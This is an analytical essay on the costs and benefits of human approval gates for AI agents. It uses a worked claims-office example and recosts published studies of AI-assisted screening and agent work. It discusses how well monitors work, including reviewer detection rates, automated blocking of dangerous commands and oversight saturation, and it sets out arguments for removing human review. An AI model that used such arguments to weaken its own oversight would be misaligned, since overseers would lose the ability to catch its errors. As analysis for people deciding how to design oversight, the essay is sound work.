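The benefit of an approval gate seems to depend on what users must approve. Claude Code users reject its plans far more often than its individual commands. Rejecting a plan changes the direction of the work, a kind of control that people evidently want. Approving one harmless command after another gives them little control and teaches them little.

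One way to distinguish checking that users want to do from checking that is shifted onto them is to make approvals optional and see who keeps them. Someone who switches approvals back on for risky work wants to do the checking, so that time is not a shifted cost. Defaults complicate this test because some people will keep whichever mode they are given without thinking about it. If the home user with 100 prompts a day would have read ten of the commands anyway, the shifted cost falls only from $11.26 to about $10.

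Reviewing other people's work can change from a benefit into a burden shifted onto the reviewer, even if it takes the same time. Lamb used to enjoy reviewing contributions to Apache projects because it taught new techniques and helped newcomers learn. Now many review comments get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, and Lamb doubts that either side learns much from them. Lamb plans to spend that time on contributions from people who use the software.

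## One workflow costed three ways

Compared with having no gate, the claims office's approval gate makes each decision cost 13 times as much, take 31 times as long or cost 29% less, depending on the account. All three figures are for the same office using the same AI system.

| Account | With the gate | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a decision | $6.50 | $0.50 | 13 times |
| Elapsed time, one reviewer | 62 minutes | 2 minutes | 31 times |
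| Elapsed time, two reviewers | 9.5 minutes | 2 minutes | about 5 times |
| Decisions a day at present demand | 72 | 72 | none |
| Most decisions possible in a day | 80 | 720 | 9 times |
| Cost if a reviewer's minute is worth $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 | none |
| Cost if it is worth $2 | $12.50 | $0.50 | 25 times |
| Cost with escaped errors, 60% detection | $14.50 | $20.50 | gate is 29% cheaper |
| Cost with escaped errors, 13.6% detection | $23.78 | $20.50 | gate is 16% dearer |

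The first row adds six minutes of the reviewer's pay to the price of the run.

A draft spends 54 of its 62 minutes in line, 6 under review and 2 in the run. A second reviewer cuts the time in line to 1.5 minutes and the total to 9.5, but raises the cost of each decision from $7.17 to $13.83 when reviewers' pay is spread over the day's 72 decisions. Quoting $6.50 together with 9.5 minutes leaves out the second reviewer's pay.

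The office decides 72 claims a day with or without the gate because only 72 arrive. The reviewer could finish at most 80 a day, and if that many arrived, the line would keep growing. One copy of the AI system could finish 720 by running day and night. That is nine times the reviewer's limit because the system works three times as many hours and takes a third as long per claim, but the insurer gains from this only if it has ten times as many claims to decide.

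The next two rows keep the review at six minutes but change the value of each minute. A minute is worth nothing extra when the reviewer has time to spare, and $2 when 20 valuable contracts are also waiting.

The last two rows add the cost of errors that get through. Without a gate, errors cost an average of $20 a decision. An alert reviewer lets 40% of them pass, which costs $8. A reviewer who caught only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands, would let through errors costing $17.28 and add $6 of labor.

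### Which question each account answers

The cost of a decision is the right figure for next year's budget, when the office can change how many people it employs. It is misleading for this month's budget because the office must pay the reviewer's salary whether or not the gate exists. Removing the gate saves nothing until the office cuts the reviewer's hours or finds them other work.

The average elapsed time per claim is 62 minutes, but under the standard queue formula about one claim in seven takes more than two working hours and about one in 50 takes more than four. An office that promises a decision within two hours therefore needs more spare capacity than the average suggests.

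A manager deciding what an expert should read next needs to know the opportunity cost rather than the wage, which is the same whether the expert reads a draft or a contract.

Whether to have the gate at all depends on the rows that include errors. With a reviewer's minute at $2 and 60% detection, a gated decision costs $12.50 plus $8 in errors the reviewer misses, for a total of $20.50, the same as an ungated one. The totals match because each minute of review prevents $2 of errors on average, which is also what the minute costs. If the reviewer's time is worth more than that on other work, the drafts should go out unread.

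### Choices that inflate or shrink the gap

The choice of comparison makes the largest difference. Someone selling an autonomous agent will compare the $6.50 with $0.50, while someone selling an assistant will compare it with the $60 that an unaided decision costs, and both comparisons are accurate for this office.

The ratio of gated to ungated cost rises almost in proportion to the reviewer's wage. At $30 an hour, a gated decision would cost 7 times as much as an ungated one, and at $120 an hour it would cost 25 times as much.

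The estimate also needs to account for other work the reviewer does during runs and waiting time. If the reviewer had to watch each run, a decision would cost $8.50, or 17 times as much as an ungated one. Wrongly counting the whole hour between a finished draft and its approval as paid work would raise the figure to $60.50, or 121 times the ungated cost.

The comparison also depends on whose costs are counted. A claimant who held on the phone for the whole 62 minutes would lose about $28 worth of time at the official US rate for waiting, compared with 91 cents without the gate. Counting customers' losses from escaped errors, however, favors the gate. If customers bore half of the $1,000 that each error costs, the insurer's own costs would be $10.50 with or without the gate.

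The ratio of gated to ungated decision time can also grow when the gated system gets faster. If the AI system became ten times as fast, a gated decision would take 60.2 minutes instead of 62, and an ungated one 12 seconds instead of 2 minutes. The ratio would rise from 31 to about 300, although claimants in the gated office would get their answers slightly sooner.

### Throughput accounting

Factory managers have a method, throughput accounting, for systems limited by one scarce resource. It comes from Eliyahu Goldratt's novel *The Goal* (1984). *Throughput accounting and the theory of constraints, part 2*, written by an examiner for the accountancy body ACCA, defines throughput as a product's selling price minus the cost of its materials. The more familiar measure, contribution, also subtracts labor and variable overheads. Goldratt reasoned that a factory can't hire and fire by the day,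 so nearly every cost except materials is fixed in the short run.

The factory then ranks its products by

return per bottleneck hour = throughput per unit / hours the unit needs on the bottleneck

In the examiner's example, one product earns the most per unit, but the factory should make another first because it earns more per hour on the slowest machine.

A claims office doesn't sell its reviews, but it can use the loss a review prevents in place of throughput. This gives the same ranking as the shadow price, with contracts at $300 an hour ahead of drafts at $120.

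The throughput accounting ratio is the return per hour divided by the cost of the hour, and it should be above 1. If the reviewer earns $60 an hour, the ratio is 5 for contracts and 2 for drafts. At a 13.6% detection rate, the ratio for drafts falls to 0.45.

Goldratt's method has five steps:

1. Find the bottleneck.
2. Get as much out of it as possible.
3. Make everything else keep pace with it.
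4. Add capacity there.
5. Start again, because the bottleneck will have moved.

The first step identifies demand as the claims office's bottleneck, so removing the gate would not produce any more decisions. If the reviewer were the bottleneck, the third step would mean leaving the AI system idle for much of the day, because running it around the clock would add 640 unread drafts to the pile every day.

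The fifth step shows why removing a gate may bring only a small gain. ACCA's examiner describes a company whose slowest machine makes 500 units a week when customers want 1,000. Upgrading only that machine would lose money because another machine would soon limit production, but upgrading all three would be profitable. A software team that stops reviewing code may likewise end up waiting for tests or for customers to absorb the changes.

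Treating wages as fixed makes sense for a decision about today's work. Over a year, though, an office can hire or let people go, so leaving out pay would make review look free.

Goldratt attacked the belief, then common in American factories, that every person and machine should always be busy. ACCA explains that managers wanted this because it kept the cost per unit low. The same belief would lead the claims office to fill the reviewer's 48 spare minutes, which would lengthen the queue.

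### Costs counted twice

It is easy to overstate the cost of review by adding the reviewer's wage to the shadow price. The claims office's shadow price of $2 a minute is the loss a minute of review prevents, measured, like throughput, before subtracting the reviewer's pay. The office pays for that minute whatever the reviewer reads, so using it for one draft costs only the value of its next best use. Adding the $1 wage gives $3 a minute, or $18 a review. A gated decision then appears to cost $26.50 including errors, $6 more than an ungated one, when the two cost the same.

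The wage should be added to the shadow price only if the shadow price is already net of wages, as it is when based on contribution. A draft review is worth $6 after the reviewer's $6 of pay, or $1 a minute. Adding the wage of $1 a minute gives the correct total of $2 a minute.

Lijo withdrew an earlier benchmark that contained a different mistake. It started from the time people took to finish tasks with AI, which already included repairing bad drafts, and then added time for redoing those drafts. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 30 with AI, counting repairs, and one draft in ten is wrong. The true saving is 50%, but the benchmark would have reported 40%. The reported saving was always too low by exactly the error rate of the drafts, which is 10 percentage points in this example.

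Delay can also be counted twice. If an office prices a reviewer's minute by the waiting it causes for the claims behind it, it can't add the cost of that waiting separately. The $1,000 for an escaped error also shouldn't include an hour of repair that already appears in the reviewer's touch time.

### The argument that slow people must lose

Branwen's prediction that gated systems will lose because people are slow has newer versions. *The End of Code Review* (2026) calls the wait for review an "increasingly unacceptable tax on software teams". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that oversight can impose large costs on companies that deploy agents and undermine their main selling point, which is that they work alone. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

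1. Every step needs review.
2. Review doesn't get faster as AI improves.
3. The delay holds up the result.
4. The ungated system needs no review.
5. Reviewers are scarce.

The gap is widest where all five hold. Each one that fails narrows it, and the third or fourth can close it.

**Every step needs review.** *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the share of steps to review as something to calculate. Let a be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Unreviewed errors can also feed into later actions, and β (beta) measures how strongly. The expected cost of an action is

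(1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + β × a)

which is lowest at

a = (c − h) / (2 × β × h)

if that value lies between 0 and 1. With β at 1.5 and harm at 0.3 times the cost of a review, the best choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. Reviewing none would cost more, because errors build on one another. If the harm is greater than the cost of a review, the agent needs review at every step.

The claims office is in the second group, since a review costs $6 and prevents $12 of losses. But the premise holds there only because mistakes are expensive, and an ungated competitor would have to pay for the same mistakes. The reply fails when the competitor can leave other people to pay for its mistakes. An office that wants to skip reviews of safe steps must also be able to identify those steps, and the AI agents that Chatrath and colleagues tested differed widely in how well their stated confidence separated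 safe steps from unsafe ones.

The cost of human review need not stay constant as agents improve. In Lijo's model, a sensible reviewer spends less time checking as errors become rarer. In McKinsey's *Cost versus value*, David Tepper, who runs a company that tracks AI spending, says that a more capable model often makes its work quicker to verify, for example by cutting the time from ten minutes to two. *The End of Code Review*, which puts review at 10 to 15% of developers' working hours in large organizations, argues instead that this cost stays constant while agents catch more and more of what a person would have found, and that human review is already no longer worth its cost.

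Review sometimes gets faster only because reviewers check less, as at the software company where approvals without comment doubled. A gate also wastes money when the AI system is accurate enough, as at the claims office once fewer than 1% of drafts are wrong. Whether a team has reached that point depends on its error rate, its detection rate and the cost of an error that reviewers miss.

The approval delay doesn't always hold up the result. If the claims office sends its payments at 5 p.m., most claimants are paid on the same day with or without the gate, so the 31-fold gap in elapsed time makes no difference to them. The delay is much more likely to matter in trading, in defending a network under attack, or when an agent has hours of work left as its approver goes home. Even then, the agent can sometimes take a reversible action, such as freezing a bank card, before it gets approval.

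**The ungated system needs no review.** Tepper gives the same break-even rule that GDPval's formulas imply. An agent's chance of success must exceed the time it takes to verify its work divided by the time it takes to do the task by hand. If a task takes two hours by hand and six minutes to verify, the agent must succeed more than 5% of the time.

Tepper adds that this works only if a failure leaves the world unchanged. An agent that wrongly promises a customer a refund has created a new problem. If putting it right takes C minutes, the rule becomes

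chance of success > (time to verify + C) / (time to do the task + C)

If recovering from a failure takes ten hours, the agent in the example must succeed 84% of the time to be worth using. An approval gate that catches a failure before it takes effect removes the recovery time, C, so a fairly unreliable agent can be worth using with a gate but not without one.

The counterargument is that software can do the checking. *The End of Code Review* describes reviews by agents as instant and deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same review. But El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, a proposed method for estimating the cost of software built by agents, treats variation between runs as a basic feature of these systems and cites evidence that the amount of text processed can differ 30-fold between runs of the same task. Automated checks can still outperform people, as Anthropic's did when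 it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but an ungated system's account should include their cost.

The claims reviewer has 48 minutes a day to spare, but reviewers can be scarce in other workflows. Agents in a group multiply the work, and Reid and colleagues name producing more output than humans can review as a main cause of what they call oversight saturation, which can begin long before anything visibly fails. Where reviewers are scarce, time spent on one review keeps them from others that are worth more. This is a reason to gate the most valuable items first, but it doesn't justify abolishing gates.

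The supply of good reviewers may shrink, however. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee agents for long periods lose some of the judgment the job needs. If so, an office that uses the gate to save labor today may have to pay for training later.

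An insurer without an approval gate would save $6 of labor on each claim but lose $12 more to errors. It could undercut the gated claims office only if other people bore at least half the cost of its errors, or if the gated office's reviewer caught fewer than 30% of errors.

### Recosting published comparisons

Few studies report costs for the same task done by AI alone, by AI with a reviewer, and by hand. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) does so for companies that sell made-to-order DNA, which need to check that a customer who orders a dangerous sequence has a legitimate reason. An AI system searched the web, scientific databases and sanctions lists for evidence about 41 customers, and a person then read its report and decided whether to ship, refuse or ask for more information. The figures below are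 for the best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with specialized search tools. The last two rows are recalculated from the study's numbers.

| | AI report alone | AI report and human decision | Fully manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per customer | $0.10 | $1.18 | $14.04 |
| Time per customer | 1.3 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |
| Human minutes per customer | 0 | 1.2 | 15.6 |
| Customers one person can handle in 8 hours | not applicable | 400 | 31 |

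The gated system costs about 12 times as much as the report alone and about one-twelfth as much as manual work. It takes only about twice as long as the report alone.

Acelas and colleagues describe the throughput advantage over manual screening as roughly fivefold, using the average time across AI models. This estimate adds the model's minutes to the reviewer's, as if the reviewer waited for the model to finish. A reviewer who reads one report while the system prepares the next spends 1.2 minutes on each customer instead of 15.6, a thirteenfold gain.

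The study prices the reviewer's time at $54 an hour, based on salaries advertised for customer service jobs at large DNA companies. At half that wage, gated screening would cost 64 cents, or about 6 times as much as the report alone instead of 12. Manual work would still cost 11 times as much as gated screening.

The comparison with the report alone also makes the gate look too expensive, because the report does not include a decision. Only the $1.18 and $14.04 versions end with an order shipped, refused or held. An autonomous system would have to make that decision too, and the study did not test how well either people or AI made it. The human step costs $1.08. If a wrongful shipment cost $1 million, the step would pay for itself by preventing one in about every 900,000 customers' orders. In a small test, 8 of 10 AI configurations made a relevant mistake, accepting a fake company whose web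 address imitated a real one. Acelas and colleagues want people to keep the final decision.

The study leaves out the cost of writing the prompts, connecting the tools, training staff and corresponding with customers afterwards. Two of the researchers, who had relevant experience but no special training for the task, provided the manual baseline. The study measured human review time with only one AI configuration.

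In a second example, the ranking of the options changes more than once. Goh, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, simulated 10,000 women over 50 years, with 40% attending each screening. They compared having each scan read by two radiologists, by one radiologist and an AI system, or by the AI system alone. Costs are in Singapore dollars (SGD). A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life weighted by the person's health.

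| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one scan | SGD 110 | SGD 97.50 | SGD 80 |
| Total cost of screening, tests and treatment | SGD 19.18 million | SGD 18.86 million | SGD 20.53 million |
| False alarms | 1,761 | 1,225 | 4,096 |
| QALYs | 218,460.4 | 218,476.3 | 218,532.4 |

AI alone costs the least per scan but the most over the whole program, mainly because it calls back more than three times as many healthy women as a radiologist working with AI. Goh and colleagues conclude that keeping the radiologist gives the most favorable balance.

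But they compare each AI option with two radiologists, and comparing the AI options with each other gives a different result. AI alone costs SGD 1.67 million more than the gated version and yields 56 more QALYs, or about SGD 29,700 per QALY. That is below Singapore's usual limit of about SGD 50,000, which the study adopts, so AI alone is the better buy. In the study's simulations, AI alone is also the better buy when a QALY is valued above about SGD 35,000 to 40,000.

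The study counts only the health system's costs, and including patients' time and worry could reverse the order again. AI alone causes 2,871 more false alarms than the gated version. If each one cost the woman more than roughly SGD 400 in lost time and anxiety, keeping the radiologist would again be the better choice. The differences between the workflows are small, about two days of healthy life per woman, and they depend on how readily the AI system raises an alarm. A stricter setting might remove many of the false alarms.

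The review *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* includes a 2021 study by Xie and colleagues in which screening a patient for diabetic eye disease cost $77 with human graders, $66 with AI alone and $62 with AI and human graders together. The two AI methods detected the same share of disease, but AI alone wrongly flagged 18% of healthy patients, compared with 0.4% for AI with human graders.

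Studies of agents doing office work often leave out the cost of checking. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that people charged an average of $24.79 a task, while an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39, a saving of 90%. It acknowledges that a person may still need to verify the work. If verifying took 27% as long as doing the task, as review did in GDPval, the cost would rise to $9.08 and the saving would fall to 63%.

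*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes an agent system that continuously improves two software products. It puts the cost of a merged pull request at $0.38, about 1,800 times cheaper than an engineer's $600 to $1,000. When a month of the system is compared with a month of an engineer's pay, the gap is only 43 times. Both of the system's costs include subscriptions and computing but no human time. One 20-minute review at $1 a minute would raise the cost of a pull request to $20.38, making it 29 to 49 times cheaper than an engineer's, assuming the system's pull requests are as large and useful.

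### What an honest comparison should report

The following list draws partly on Lijo's checklist for claims about time saved.

- **The alternative.** The report should say whether the comparison is with unaided work or with the same model without the gate, and whether each version ends in the same usable result.
- **Human minutes, separately from dollars.** Readers can then apply their own wage or shadow price. El-Ramly's method, which nobody has yet tested on real projects, keeps model charges, human oversight and infrastructure on separate lines because any of them may turn out to be the largest.
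- **Elapsed time, divided by cause.** *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) separates the time its agents spent working from idle time caused by usage limits and from the later rounds of human review. A gate's report should add the time each item waited in line.
- **The load.** A waiting time means little without the number of reviewers, their working hours and how busy they were.
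- **Errors in the finished work.** Somebody who doesn't know which version produced a result should check samples from all of them, including the ungated one. The report should also say who pays for the errors that escape.
- **Every run.** Failed and repeated runs cost money and reviewers' time, and an average over successes hides them.
- **The type of average.** METR's 2025 data supported slowdowns of 19%, 24% or 34%, depending on the summary.
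- **Differences as well as ratios.** "60 minutes longer" and "31 times as long" describe the same delay, but only the first tells a claimant how long to wait.
- **Where the answer changes.** For the claims office's gate, the report would give the break-even detection rate of 30% and, with an alert reviewer, the break-even error cost of $500.
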